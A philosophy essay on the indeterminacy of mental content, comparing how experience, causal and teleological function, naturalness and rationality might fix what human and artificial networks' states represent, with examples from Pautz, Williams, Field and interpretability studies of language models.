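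In *Consciousness Meets Lewisian Interpretation Theory*, Pautz (2021) recasts Lewis's Karl as a conscious human ancestor without language. A rock flies towards Karl and he moves away. The natural interpretation is that he believes a rock is coming and doesn't want it to hit him. But his behaviour also fits the interpretation that he believes the rock is moving away, wants it to hit him, and thinks that moving will magically make it turn round and do so. So do infinitely many others. Pautz rules them out by appealing to Karl's experience. Seeing a rock approach gives Karl a reason to believe that one is approaching, and the best interpretations are the ones that make him most rational, given such reasons and his dispositions to act.

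Sometimes experience doesn't provide enough reasons. If Karl repeatedly takes three shells and strings them into a necklace, he can see that there are three, so the best interpretation says that he believes it. Suppose that a hidden mechanism in his brain also makes him wave his arms when, and only when, he faces a pile of exactly 167 shells. Perhaps he believes that there are 167 shells and wants to wave at piles of 167, or perhaps he mistakenly believes that there are 168 and wants to wave at piles of 168. Nobody can see the difference between 167 shells and 168, so his experience favours neither interpretation. Pautz concludes that Karl has no belief about the exact number.

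Robot Karl behaves and functions much like Karl but isn't conscious of anything. Pautz says there are bound to be many equally good interpretations of its perceptions, evidence, beliefs and desires taken together, with no single best one. Karl, in the shell case, lacks an experience that would distinguish 167 from 168, while Robot Karl has no experiences to distinguish any one thing from another.

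### Where the candidates disagree

One more example belongs with these. Saul Kripke defined a function called "quus" that resembles addition:

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57;
x quus y = 5, otherwise.

Suppose someone has never added a number as large as 57. Every sum they have done fits "plus" and "quus" equally well, but for 68 and 57, plus gives 125 and quus gives 5. If only past use fixed content, both functions would remain candidates, and they could differ on the very next sum. If dispositions count too, the answer the person would give to 68 + 57 can distinguish the two. Pautz therefore uses versions of quus that differ from plus only for numbers too large for anyone to compute. There are infinitely many of these, and no one has a disposition that would distinguish them from plus.

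The same is true of a network that does arithmetic. Its weights determine how it would answer any sum that fits in its input, so engineers can rule out Kripke's original function by testing. If the network starts to give wrong answers to very long sums, they must also choose whether to say that it adds badly or that it computes some other function well.

| Candidates | What makes both available | Where they disagree |
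|---|---|---|
| Rabbits, or undetached rabbit parts | Wherever one is present, so is the other | Nowhere, if the interpreter adjusts expressions such as "exactly one" |
| Plus, or Pautz's versions of quus | They agree on every sum that anyone computes | Some sums too large for anyone |
| Outer black, or inner red | A law of nature joins them | Black rocks from elsewhere with no red inside |
| Blue, or yellow | The state has a mixed history | Everything blue and everything yellow |
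| 167 shells, or 168 shells | A change in what Karl wants hides the difference | Every pile of 167 or 168 shells |
| A rock approaching, or a rock moving away | Changes in Karl's desires and other beliefs hide the difference | Every rock that is doing either |

The first three rows show only clusters of near-equivalent candidates. They include the two most famous examples in this literature, and one of them has infinitely many candidates. But within the range where the candidates agree, acting on the wrong one would leave no one worse off. If all the indeterminacy in a network's contents were like this, it would be hard to find a practical question it affected.

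Many ordinary things are either blue or yellow but not both. However, blue and yellow are only two candidates, and the case depends on an unusual history.

The last two rows come closest to wild openness. Although 167 and 168 are close, no pile contains exactly 167 shells and also exactly 168, so one interpretation makes Karl right every time he waves and the other makes him wrong every time. An interpreter could also choose 1,000 instead of 168, so long as Karl then wants to wave at piles of 1,000.

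The interpretations can diverge so far because the interpreter can change both the beliefs and the desires. These explain behaviour only in combination, so a change in one can offset a change in the other. Suppose the garden network counts running the sprinklers as a loss of 0.5 and a rabbit in the garden with the sprinklers off as a loss of 1, and gives a probability of 0.8 to a rabbit being there. Leaving the sprinklers off then has an expected loss of 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, which is more than 0.5, so it runs them. But perhaps it gives a probability of only 0.2 to a rabbit and counts one as a loss of 4. The expected loss is then 0.2 × 4 = 0.8, so it still runs the sprinklers.

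The trick is a general one. Suppose that a system chooses whichever act a has the highest total, over all the states s that the world might be in, of P(s) × U(a, s), where P is its probability for a state and U is the value to it of doing the act in that state. Replace P with any other probabilities P′ that are never zero, and replace U with

U′(a, s) = U(a, s) × P(s) / P′(s).

Every total stays the same, so the system makes the same choices. An interpreter who also changes the beliefs attributed to the network about what its acts achieve could read the network as wanting rabbits in the garden and representing water as attracting them. If behaviour in such situations were the only fact that fixed content, there would be no fact about whether the network wanted rabbits in the garden or wanted to keep them out.

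But there are facts about a network besides its behaviour. The mechanism in Karl's brain responds to piles of 167 shells and not to piles of 168. Because of this correlation, the information principle makes 167 a much better candidate for its content than 168 or 1,000. Pautz would say that the correlation gives Karl no belief, because Karl has no idea how many shells there are, and that seems right. But anyone who thinks unconscious states have content because of what they correlate with has no reason to think that the content is open in this case.

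The rock case is similar. Robot Karl's sensors respond differently to an approaching rock and a receding one, which might count as evidence for the robot and so rule out the perverse interpretation. Pautz thinks that such tracking can't replace experience, and Black-and-White Earth is one of his main reasons. But that case shows that several nearly identical tracking relations lead to neighbouring links in a causal chain, and a receding rock isn't a link in the chain from an approaching rock to the robot's sensors. His objection to tracking therefore supports a spread of contents along the chain, such as the rock and the light it reflects, but gives little support to a spread that includes the opposite of what is happening.

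The claim that Robot Karl's contents are wide open therefore needs the extra premise that, without experience, nothing about a system's inner workings or surroundings favours one interpretation over another. Pautz doesn't establish anything that strong. Even if he is wrong about consciousness, networks could still differ from people, since a network might lack some physical feature that fixes human content. Pautz also argues that if the physical facts leave the Simple System's content indeterminate, and Mary is just another physical system, her content would be indeterminate too, which is absurd. A physicalist who agrees that Mary's content is determinate can reply that some physical facts must fix it, and then ask whether the network shares them. The next section covers whether demands for rationality and naturalness would help to fix content.

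### From no unique content to no content

Some philosophers hold that an unconscious network would have no contents at all. Searle's argument starts from the fact that we always represent a thing in some particular way. The morning star and the evening star are both Venus, but thinking of Venus as one isn't the same as thinking of it as the other. Searle calls the way a thought represents its object the thought's aspectual shape. He argues that only consciousness, and no fact about neurons or behaviour, can determine an aspectual shape, so a state with no connection to consciousness has no content.

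Even if the physical facts don't pick out one way of representing a thing, it doesn't follow that the state represents nothing. Field's account of Newton's "mass" shows how to resist that inference. The word refers only partly to each of its two candidates, relativistic mass and proper mass, but Newton still used it to say many things that are true whichever candidate we choose. A network's state might likewise partly represent each of several things. This extends Field's idea beyond scientific language, which was his subject, but Searle would need a reason why it fails for unconscious states.

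Mendelovici also denies that unconscious states have content, but partial reference doesn't answer her, because indeterminacy isn't her main reason. She thinks that all content is phenomenal, and she doubts that tracking something or playing a certain role in a system could be enough for a state to represent anything. Field's account describes how one term can have several candidate referents, but it doesn't explain why a state has any.

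Horgan and Graham are less strict and allow that some unconscious states have content. One possibility they discuss is that unconscious states in the brain could get determinate content from their links to conscious states, which act as fixed points for interpreting the whole system. A network without experience has no such fixed points. Another possibility is that unconscious states carry information whose content is indeterminate but still useful for explaining behaviour. Only this second option is available for an unconscious network, so any content it has would be indeterminate.

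Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) call the outputs of language models meaningless because the models lack the right intentions. Their claim is about the words a model produces, so it doesn't settle what the model's internal states represent. It also raises the question of whether a model's intentions are absent or only indeterminate between a few contents. If meaning requires intentions and a model has none, its words mean nothing, but if its intentions are indeterminate, the natural conclusion is that its words are too.

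Pautz reaches a similar view of words for a different reason. Karl can have beliefs about 167 shells once his community has a system of number words, because the rules for using those words pick out the exact number, which his eyesight can't do. Pautz denies that a language model gets the same benefit from using the same words. He says that a robot without experiences doesn't really understand any words, even if they play roughly the same role in its inferences as they do in ours. To understand "167", one has to know what a number is, and he thinks this requires being able to experience a number of things. He doesn't argue for this at length, and readers who don't share the intuition will probably think that a model which counts, adds and corrects its own mistakes knows well enough what a number is.

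Pautz's account of Karl's beliefs nevertheless allows for content without a single best interpretation. On this account, Karl believes something if he believes it according to all the best interpretations, which is in effect a supervaluationist rule. In the shell case, the best interpretations differ on the number, but Pautz doesn't infer that Karl has no belief about the pile. He says that creatures without language have only approximate beliefs about large numbers, so Karl might believe that there are a great many shells.

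Pautz states the rule for creatures with a history of conscious experience, and he counts it as an advantage that his theory needn't attribute Karl's beliefs to an unconscious duplicate that works from a giant look-up table. But one could keep the rule and drop the requirement of experience. An unconscious robot on Black-and-White Earth might compare a black rock with a white one. On one interpretation it represents the outer colours, black and white, and on the other the inner colours, red and green. On both, it represents the rocks as differing in colour, so by this rule it believes that they differ.

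How much we can truly say about what the robot's states represent depends on how far the interpretations diverge. If every assignment of contents were admissible, partial reference would still let us say that the states have content, but there would be almost nothing we could truly say they represent. A defender of Searle could fairly reply that this is content in name only. That reply is much weaker when the candidates lie on one causal chain, as in the example of the two rocks.

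Some of people's thoughts are indeterminate too. Pautz contrasts the thought that 68 plus 57 equals 125, which he considers perfectly precise, with the thought that democracy is in trouble, which he calls "quite indeterminate". He says a theory of content must explain both the determinacy and the indeterminacy. Defenders of cognitive phenomenology can say that some brain states produce experiences with determinate contents and others produce experiences with indeterminate ones, but he finds this unilluminating. He also accepts indeterminacy in Newton's "mass", and in a frog whose brain state might represent food or a black dot. No one concludes that a person who worries about democracy is thinking about nothing. So indeterminacy alone can't show that a network's states have no content, and it is more useful to compare how much indeterminacy there is in people and in networks.

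### Who can list the candidates?

Searle raised a different objection to Quine in 1987. Someone who says there is no fact about whether a speaker means rabbits or undetached rabbit parts must understand the difference. Searle thinks we do understand it, and that each of us knows in our own case which one we mean. If that is right, indeterminacy can't be universal, because only someone with determinate thoughts could list the candidates.

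This objection is more of a problem for Quine than for the claim that an unconscious network's contents are indeterminate, because the people who study the network could have determinate thoughts while the network has none. Still, the objection seems to make consciousness necessary for stating the problem. Kriegel's theory gives consciousness a larger role, since the conscious states of an ideal interpreter supply the network's content. But if two contents fit all the facts equally well, an ideal interpreter might well find no reason to ascribe one rather than the other, and the network's content would then be indeterminate on Kriegel's theory too.

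Field's treatment of the square roots of −1 suggests an answer to Searle. Field thinks our "i" is indeterminate between the two roots, but we can still list the candidates for the foreign sign `/` by saying that it partly refers to i and partly to −i. Whichever root our "i" stands for, our "−i" stands for the other, so the list always covers the same two numbers. The list is therefore correct on every admissible interpretation of our words, even though there is no fact about which name goes with which number.

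The same may be true of rabbits. Suppose that an observer's words "rabbit" and "undetached rabbit part" are themselves indeterminate. The observer uses them for different things, so any interpretation that respects this use will give them different referents. "The network's state has at least these two candidates" can then be supertrue without either word having a single determinate referent. Listing candidates requires only words whose referents differ on every such interpretation, which is less than Searle demands.

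Searle appeals to what we know in our own case. I seem to know that by "rabbit" I mean rabbits and not undetached rabbit parts. But if the interpretation of "means" varies with the interpretation of the words it describes, as Field says of "refers", then "By 'rabbit' I mean rabbits" is true on every admissible interpretation of the speaker's language. The speaker would be right to feel certain of it even if there were no fact about which interpretation was correct, so the certainty is not evidence of determinate content.

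This reply works less well for experience itself. Pautz grants that indeterminacy may be acceptable for rabbits and addition, but says it isn't acceptable for the colours and smells we are conscious of. Letting words vary together explains how a sentence about reference can be supertrue, but it doesn't make it easier to believe that there is no fact about whether someone's hallucination is bluish or yellowish. If experience does fix some contents in a way that physical facts can't, those contents most likely concern sensory qualities, which are very different from rabbits, numbers and most of what people care about in a network's goals.

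Stephen Leeds doubted that we can make sense of indeterminacy in the language we are now using. An English speaker who is asked what "rabbit" refers to can answer "rabbits", and there may be nothing more to say. Several English translations of a foreign word might be equally good, but an English speaker doesn't need to translate "rabbit". On this view, calling a network's state indeterminate only means that we have several equally good ways of putting its content into our words.

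One reply comes from Field's account of belief, on which people can treat a question in their own language as having no answer by giving no credence to either side, without translating anything. This seems a reasonable account of how we treat some borderline cases of "rich". But even if Leeds is right, consciousness has no special role. English is the fixed point for an English speaker because it is the language they use, and the argument doesn't depend on what using it feels like. An unconscious system that used English could answer "rabbits" on the same grounds.

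## The case that only near-equivalent candidates would remain

Many philosophers reject the premise that only experience could favour one interpretation of a network over another. They hold that content depends on what causes a state, what the state is for, how natural the candidates are, or how reasonable an interpretation makes the system, and none of these obviously requires experience. If they are right, these factors rule out the wildest interpretations, and the remaining candidates mostly agree about everything the network has dealt with so far.

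### The frog and the fly

A passing fly causes a state in a frog's visual system that makes the frog snap. Small pellets that experimenters flick past the frog cause the same state. On a crude causal theory, the state represents whatever causes it, so its content would be "fly or pellet" and the frog would never be wrong.

Teleological theories allow for error by appealing to functions. A heart's function is to pump blood because pumping blood kept earlier animals alive, and a heart that has stopped still has that function. Similarly, the frog's state exists because it helped earlier frogs to eat, so it is in error when a pellet sets it off. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Semantics, teleological (teleosemantics)* (1998) treats this explanation of error as an advantage over other naturalistic theories.

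But people disagree about what the state helped earlier frogs to detect. Ruth Millikan says it was food, since a frog gains nothing by swallowing something inedible. Karen Neander says it was small, dark, moving things, since those are what the frog's visual system picks out. Many people would just say flies. Papineau, in *Teleosemantics*, describes any representation as dividing the possibilities that make it true from those that don't, and these candidates divide them differently.

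| In front of the frog | Fly | Food | Small dark moving thing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fly buzzes past | true | true | true |
| Nothing is there | false | false | false |
| An edible beetle flies past | false | true | true |
| An experimenter flicks a pellet past | false | false | true |
| A fly sits still on a leaf | true | true | false |

Suppose flies are the only small dark things that move around the frog's pond. The three candidates then agree every time the frog snaps. They disagree about pellets, which the pond doesn't contain, and about flies that sit still, which don't make the frog snap. If the pond has beetles too, "fly" becomes a worse candidate than "food", because earlier frogs also fed on beetles. The frog's history rules out all but a small cluster of candidates. It excludes "heron" and "no fly here", for example, because the state didn't help frogs to eat by detecting herons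 or the absence of flies.

### Functions that come from training

A network didn't evolve, but training may play the role that evolution plays for organisms. Engineers change the network's weights in small steps that reduce its errors, so a state may exist because it helped reduce them. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), argue that the training of language models is enough like evolution to satisfy teleological theories.

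The function of the garden network's rabbit state would then depend on how the engineers scored the network. If they ran it in real gardens and penalised it for every lettuce a rabbit ate, it would have gained by responding to rabbits but not by responding to imitations, since cardboard rabbits eat nothing. If they instead trained it on labelled photographs, none of which showed a cardboard rabbit, responding to rabbits and responding to their usual signs would have earned the same score, so both candidates would survive. The engineers could add photographs of cardboard rabbits labelled "no rabbit", but there would always be some other imitation they hadn't thought of.

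Teleological theories are controversial, according to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, because they make an organism's present thoughts depend on its history. On these theories, two networks with identical weights could differ in content if engineers had trained them differently, and no test of their behaviour would reveal the difference. Someone who downloads a network without knowing how its makers trained it would not know some of the facts that fix its contents, but this ignorance would not make the contents indeterminate.

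### What functions leave open

In *The Metaphysics of Representation*, the philosopher Robert Williams (2020) bases a larger theory of representation on functions. Williams's summary of the book (2021) starts with a thermostat whose metal strip bends as the room warms. Each bend represents a range of temperatures because it has the function, within the thermostat, of being produced by them. Human perceptual states get their contents in roughly the same way. Beliefs need something more, because a belief can be false when nothing has malfunctioned. For example, someone with good evidence that a garden wall will be standing tomorrow may believe that it will, and be wrong because the wall falls.

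Even in perception, functions leave a surprising amount open. Suppose one part of a network's state names a rabbit called Flopsy, another part stands for being furry, and together they represent that Flopsy is furry. Let f be a rule that swaps Flopsy with the garden shed and leaves everything else alone. Now reinterpret every name-like part a and every predicate-like part P:

new referent of a = f(old referent of a)

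new P applies to f(x) exactly when old P applies to x

The name now refers to the shed. But the "furry" part now applies to the shed and not to Flopsy, so the whole state is still true exactly when Flopsy is furry. Similar swaps work for any objects and any states. Williams (2005), in *The Inscrutability of Reference*, discusses arguments like this one, which would show, if sound, that there is no fact about whether "London" refers to London or to Sydney.

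Williams accepts in *Reply to Critics* (2021) that functions can't exclude such swaps. His example is a spatial relation, but the point also holds for fur. Whenever Flopsy is furry, the shed necessarily has the swapped property, so a state with the function of responding to one fact also has the function of responding to the other. To avoid this, a theory would need a notion of cause or function that distinguishes between facts even when neither can obtain without the other.

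Every whole state keeps its truth conditions under the swapped interpretations, so the indeterminacy is less extreme than it sounds. These interpretations are near-equivalent across every possible case, and any outcome that is the network's goal under one of them is its goal under all of them.

A different problem, Williams's bubble puzzle, is more serious for claims about goals. Perception and action only ever concern a limited region around the subject. Another relation could match "closer than" for everything inside that region and reverse it outside. A state with the function of responding to one relation seems to have the function of responding to the other, because the two have always coincided. Williams thinks this region could include the surroundings of all the subject's ancestors. For a network, it might include everything in its training and use so far. These candidates do differ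 in truth conditions, and the difference could matter when the network first works in a new garden.

Chalmers, in *Interpretivism and Inferentialism*, thinks perception can solve the puzzle. Suppose a subject perceives nothing more than 100 metres away. If perception fixes the content of "one metre apart", the subject can still think of something 200 metres away by chaining steps of one metre. Williams answers that functions give contents to whole perceptual states, and that we would need a further rule to give contents to their parts. The obvious rules seem to fit the deviant relation equally well. That seems right, because a chain of steps goes outside the bubble only if "one metre apart" means the same there as it does inside.

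### Naturalness as simplicity

David Lewis had a way to exclude the deviant relation. When two interpretations fit the other facts equally well, he preferred the one that assigns the more natural properties. A property is more natural the better it marks real similarities, as charge does among electrons. "Grue" is less natural because it groups unlike things, applying to green things examined before a certain date and to blue things otherwise.

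Williams (2007), in *Eligibility and Inscrutability*, argues that the preference for interpretations that respect the world's similarities follows from Lewis's general account of simplicity. An interpretation is a theory, and we prefer simple theories. Lewis measured a theory's simplicity by the length of its definitions in a language whose basic terms stand only for fundamental physical properties and relations. The swap of Flopsy with the shed, the bubble relation and quus each need an extra clause, so each makes for a longer theory. Pautz also relies on naturalness. He says that once Karl's community can think about large numbers, addition is the simplest rule that fits their use of "+", although their dispositions are finite and prone to error.

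Naturalness may even separate rabbits from undetached rabbit parts, which functions can't do. A definition of the parts has to include a definition of "rabbit" and add something about parts and attachment. A list of the usual signs of a rabbit would also be long, but a single sign, such as a shape with two long ears, might have a shorter physical definition than "rabbit". In the frog's case, "small dark moving thing" almost certainly has a shorter definition than "fly", even though biologists would consider flies the more natural group.

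Williams also shows that the measure can select an absurd interpretation. His argument uses a result in logic:

1. Any consistent theory in an ordinary logical language has an interpretation on which all its sentences are true and its terms refer only to numbers.
2. The length of the recipe for that interpretation depends on the theory and its language, not on how complicated the physical world is.
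3. A physical definition of "rabbit" gets longer as the route from fundamental particles to rabbits gets more complicated.
4. So in a sufficiently complicated world, the interpretation about numbers is the simpler one, and people who seem to talk about rabbits are talking about numbers.

No one should accept that conclusion, so simplicity in this sense can't be enough. The example is a weaker objection to a theory that also requires the right causes or functions, since numbers don't cause anything in a camera.

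A different measure of simplicity might help. One option is to count some large-scale properties as natural in their own right, which Williams (2011) calls macronaturalism in *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility*. In the 2020 book, Williams instead measures the simplicity of a theory of someone's public language in the basic terms of that person's own inner language. In a review for *Mind*, Pautz asks what the measure would be for a speaker with no inner language. Nobody knows whether a network has one. If we used the network's own features as the basic terms, a candidate could be very simple in those terms and still take us pages to describe. Still, a relation that reverses at the edge of the bubble is less simple than one that doesn't, on any measure whose basic terms don't already include that edge. Naturalness is therefore better at removing artificial candidates than at choosing between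 two fairly simple ones.

### Karl and the rock

In an interview for Imperfect Cognitions' *The Nature of Representation* (2015), Williams describes a view on which mental states have whatever content makes sense of the agent's actions given the evidence. One way to argue for indeterminacy is to try to show that "wild and crazy" interpretations can do this as well as sensible ones.

Karl's step away from the flying rock has a sensible reading and a perverse one, on which he wants the rock to hit him. Both readings make him structurally rational, meaning that his beliefs are consistent and he does what he thinks will get him what he wants. Lewis demanded more. The best interpretation should also make him substantively rational, so that he responds well to his reasons. The perverse reading fails this test in three ways:

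- He has reason to believe that the rock is coming towards him.
- He has reason to want to avoid the pain.
- He has reason to believe that he can avoid the rock by stepping aside.

The aim is only to minimise unreasonableness, so someone whose behaviour was regularly out of step with the evidence could still count as having irrational beliefs.

The same demand blocks the trick of changing a network's beliefs and desires together. Suppose that running the sprinklers counts as a loss of c for the garden network, a rabbit with the sprinklers off counts as a loss of L, and p is its probability that a rabbit is there. The network runs the sprinklers when p × L is greater than c. If p can be anything, so can the ratio of L to c. But suppose the evidence determines which p is reasonable in each situation, and engineers find that the network switches over at p = 0.5. Then

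0.5 × L = c, so L = 2c.

The evidence has fixed the network's beliefs, and the behaviour then fixes the size of the loss it assigns to a rabbit relative to the loss it assigns to running the sprinklers. Doubling both losses would not change the behaviour, but that is also true of people, since degrees of desire have no obvious absolute scale.

Williams uses the demand for reasonableness to explain why naturalness matters. We explain what we observe with general hypotheses, and grue-like properties don't explain anything, so an interpretation that puts them in our hypotheses makes us look worse at responding to evidence. Imogen Dickie objected that this works only where natural properties do explain what we observe. Suppose Sally sees red balls turn upwards and concludes that all red balls do, but a demon is hitting them with a tennis racket on a whim. Redness explains nothing there, so Williams's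 account seems to give no reason why Sally's concept should stand for redness rather than a grue-like variant. Williams answers that her hypothesis is still a good explanation of her data, even though it is false. If that is right, a network could have ordinary contents even if engineers trained it in a simulation where the program's code, rather than the objects' apparent properties, determined what happened.

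### Where the evidence comes from

The demand for reasonableness can't rule out any candidates until something determines what the subject's evidence is. Pautz and Williams agree on most of what follows from the evidence but disagree about where that evidence comes from.

Pautz derives reasons for belief from experience, whereas Williams derives them from the functions of perceptual states. On Williams's theory, Karl has reason to believe that a rock is coming because his perceptual state has the function of being produced by approaching things. Pautz (2021) imagines a creature with exactly our internal makeup but no history and no connection to any surroundings. He thinks it would have our experiences, and so would have reasons for belief, although none of its states would have the functions that Williams requires.

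Williams denies that such a creature would have reasons. Following Alvin Plantinga, he holds that a reason for belief can arise only in a properly working system, in a part whose purpose is to produce true beliefs. He admits that it takes effort not to attribute contents to the creature. But he says it takes similar effort not to think that its reddish experience is supposed to be a response to something red, and this thought is false if nothing in the creature has a function. He also says he has no theory of what experience is.

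In his other objection, Pautz returns to Black-and-White Earth, where functions don't settle which colour a visual state is about. On Williams's theory, there might then be no fact about which belief the viewer has reason to hold. Pautz infers that there would also be no fact about the viewer's experience, and he again rejects this conclusion.

Neither objection counts against applying Williams's theory to an unconscious network, because the network has no experiences that could be duplicated or have an indeterminate character. If its evidence is indeterminate between two links in a causal chain, we can accept that. Defending Pautz's conclusion about Robot Karl also requires the claim that only conscious subjects have reasons for belief, which Pautz mentions in the review that some people hold.

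### What a network could have as evidence

If evidence requires experience, the garden network has no evidence. Only the structural part of the demand for reasonableness then applies, and we could just as well interpret the network as wanting rabbits in the garden and expecting water to attract them.

On Williams's theory, the network can have evidence. Suppose that rabbits ran away when the sprinklers came on during training, and that some of the network's states have the function of registering this. The network then has reason to believe that water drives rabbits away. An interpretation on which it believes the opposite makes it unreasonable for no gain. If it believes that water drives rabbits away and runs the sprinklers when it detects a rabbit, the natural conclusion is that it wants the rabbit to leave.

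This conclusion may hold even if only conscious subjects have reasons in the full sense. The network would still have states that register what water does to rabbits, and those states would help explain why it runs the sprinklers, so an interpretation that ignored them would explain the network less well. This may replace Lewis's demand with a different one, but the new demand seems to exclude the perverse reading just as well.

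It is less clear what would make a network's desires reasonable. Pautz points out that Williams says little about reasons for desire, and suggests that pain and pleasure supply some of them. A network without experience has neither. But interpreters may not need reasons for desire here, because the evidence fixes the network's beliefs, which together with its behaviour constrain its desires. Interpreters still can't use these constraints to distinguish between desires that the same behaviour has always served. The network may want rabbits to leave, or lettuces to survive, or whatever else went with a good score in training. These goals coincide as long as rabbits are the only threat to the lettuces.

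Chalmers doubts that interpretation should require reasonable desires at all. In *Interpretivism and Inferentialism*, he observes that we can easily imagine and interpret agents with no morality, and almost as easily interpret agents who refuse to learn from experience. Agents who reject the simplest deductions or never take the means to their ends are much harder to interpret. He concludes that deduction and means-end reasoning matter far more to interpretation than morality or induction. The point about morality seems especially important for networks, because interpreters who had to give a network reasonable desires wherever possible could exclude a harmful goal merely because it was harmful. If Chalmers is also right about induction, however, we can't exclude the perverse reading just because it makes the network bad at learning from evidence. We would have to rely on the contents of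 its perceptual states and what follows from them.

Williams intended the framework to cover aliens and future general AI as well as people. But according to the book's summary, predictions about an alien mind would need an account of its structure and of what is rational for it, which we don't have ready. We also lack such an account for networks.

Williams's book required each belief to correspond to a distinct inner state, so that a robot working from a giant look-up table would not count as having beliefs. Pautz objected that this would also rule out beliefs in a conscious twin of an early human if the twin's brain were a network without such separate states. Williams dropped the requirement and now holds that interpretations should suit the kind of system in question, whether its inner states are like sentences, like maps or like neither. On this version, an artificial network can have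 beliefs even if researchers never find a separate state for each one, but the look-up-table robot still has none.

A language model's evidence is further from the world than a camera's. Its input is text, so the function of its earliest states is presumably to respond to words. Suppose it reads "A rabbit is eating the lettuce." Its evidence is that the text contains these words, which is also evidence of a rabbit only if the model has reason to trust the text. In the 2025 paper, Chalmers calls it "tricky" whether such models have attitudes mainly about words or also about the world, but he thinks they can represent at least some of the world's structure. Williams's account of naturalness offers some support for this. If a model predicts text partly by using general hypotheses about what rabbits do, interpreting those hypotheses as about rabbits may make better sense of its predictions than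 interpreting them as about a long list of word patterns. But the model's fluency alone doesn't show that it works this way.

### Language models

Philosophers have begun to apply these constraints to language models, mostly to ask whether the models represent anything. Goldstein and Levinstein take five conditions from theories of representation and argue that language models meet all of them:

- Their internal states carry information about the world.
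- Those states help to cause what the models do.
- The models reason with them in ways familiar from ordinary psychology.
- The structure of the states mirrors the structure of what they represent.
- The states come from a process of selection.

Their main example is Othello-GPT, a network that researchers trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without describing the rules or the board. The researchers then trained separate classifiers, called probes, to predict from the network's internal activity whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or blank. The probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time. Chalmers describes a further test in which researchers changed the activity for a black tile on the square e4 into the activity for a white one, and the network then chose moves that suited a white tile.

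This is good evidence that the state has something to do with e4, but it leaves at least two candidates. The state might represent that there is a black tile on e4, or it might represent a fact about the list, that anyone who played those moves by the rules would end up with a black tile there. The two agree in every legal game. They would differ if someone at a real board turned a tile over when nobody was looking, but the network never had any information about real boards. Goldstein and Levinstein say it remains an interesting question exactly what in the world language models represent.

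They also set aside theories on which representation depends on experience, because it is hard to say whether an AI system could have the property these theories require. So their argument doesn't answer someone who thinks only experience makes content determinate. They are also less confident about beliefs and desires than about representation. Beliefs and desires require stable dispositions to act, and the behaviour of language models in games is, in their view, suggestive but not conclusive.

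Some experiments do remove candidates. Chalmers discusses one in which researchers edited a model called GPT-J so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model advised people to fly to Rome to see the tower, which fits the interpretation that it now believed the tower was there. But when researchers gave it the opening "Rome has a tower called", it didn't continue with "the Eiffel Tower", as a person with that belief probably would have. The edit may have changed something narrower, such as what the model says when a text mentions the tower first. Chalmers would like researchers to build a system that logs all of an AI's most important attitudes over time, but says this would ideally require a complete theory of what fixes content, which nobody has.

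Lederman and Mahowald, in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024), examine a less demanding theory, interpretationism. It holds that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. The system doesn't have to be conscious, and no particular internal state has to correspond to each belief. They argue that if this theory is true, there is evidence that language models have such attitudes. Their evidence includes cases in which a model invents a name for something new. People had never used the name for that thing, so it can't have inherited its reference from the training text. An intention to refer to the thing would explain how the name refers. Interpretationism still has to rely on something like naturalness or evidence to choose between two hypotheses that explain the behaviour equally well.

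Lederman and Mahowald defend a different explanation for old names. A photocopy of the word "Shakespeare" refers to the poet because it descends from something a person wrote, and a language model's "Shakespeare" can refer to him in much the same way. If so, the words a model takes from us may be as determinate as ours, even if it has no experiences. The content of its internal states might be more determinate too. On Williams's theory, when two creatures share a public language, interpreters should link the concepts they each pair with the same word. If a model belongs to our linguistic community, its rabbit state should then stand for whatever our concept of a rabbit stands for. That would count against its standing for signs of rabbits and, if human experience settles the matter for us, against its standing for undetached rabbit parts as well. The garden network uses no words, so it could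 not get determinate content from us in this way.

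## The case that wide indeterminacy is harmless

Swapping Flopsy with the garden shed changes what two parts of the network's state stand for, but the whole state stays true in exactly the same situations. Philosophers call such an interpretation permuted because it reshuffles what names refer to and adjusts everything else to compensate. Permuted interpretations may be the least harmful candidates, even though they are the most far-fetched.

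### Two cities

Let f be a reshuffling that swaps London and Sydney and leaves everything else alone. "London" now refers to Sydney, and "Sydney" to London. The predicate "is in England" has to change to match, so it now applies to Sydney if London is in England, to London if Sydney is in England, and to anything else if that thing is in England.

| | Ordinary interpretation | Permuted interpretation |
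|---|---|---|
| "London" refers to | London | Sydney |
| "is in England" applies to | London, Leeds, York and so on, but not Sydney | Sydney, Leeds, York and so on, but not London |
| Does the predicate apply to the referent? | yes | yes |
| "London is in England" is | true | true |

"Sydney is in England" is false on both interpretations. If London had been outside England, the permuted predicate would not have applied to Sydney, and "London is in England" would have been false on both. So "London is in England" has the same truth conditions on both interpretations, as well as the same actual truth value.

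The same goes for every other sentence, as we can see by starting with simple ones and building up:

- In a sentence made of a name and a predicate, the two changes cancel, just as they did for Flopsy and the shed.
- "Not", "and" and "or" depend only on the truth values of the sentences they attach to, and those have not changed.
- "Everything" and "something" are safe because f pairs the objects off with no gaps or repeats. Checking the new predicate against every object gives the same answers as before in a different order.
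- For other possible situations, the interpreter keeps the same f and adjusts the predicates in each situation separately.

English also has words such as "quickly", which turns one predicate into another. *The price of inscrutability* (Williams 2008) proves the result for a framework that includes them. The proof applies f to the names but keeps the meaning of each whole sentence fixed, so truth conditions can't change. "Quickly" now turns the permuted meaning of "runs" into the permuted meaning of "runs quickly". Williams only has to show that the new meanings still combine properly, and this follows from how he defines them.

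### Counting interpretations and counting gaps

Suppose that every permuted interpretation is admissible. A language with names for ten objects then has at least 10! = 3,628,800 admissible interpretations, and each name partly refers to all ten objects. In general, as Williams pointed out in 2005, every name would partly refer to every object. But each sentence has the same truth value on all these interpretations, so whatever is true on the ordinary interpretation is supertrue, whatever is false on it is superfalse, and no sentence has an indeterminate truth value.

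Two interpretations can disagree about whether a sentence is true, which leaves it in the gap. Williams makes up a name, "Lonis", which could refer to London or to Paris, while all the predicates keep their usual meanings. "Lonis is in Europe" is supertrue, but "Lonis is in England" is in the gap. Newton's "mass" is a real example. The philosopher Matti Eklund explains in *Metaphysical Vagueness and Metaphysical Indeterminacy* (2013) that "Momentum is mass times velocity" holds only of relativistic mass, and "Mass is the same in every frame of reference" holds only of proper mass. Each sentence is true on one of Field's two candidates and false on the other, so both are in the gap.

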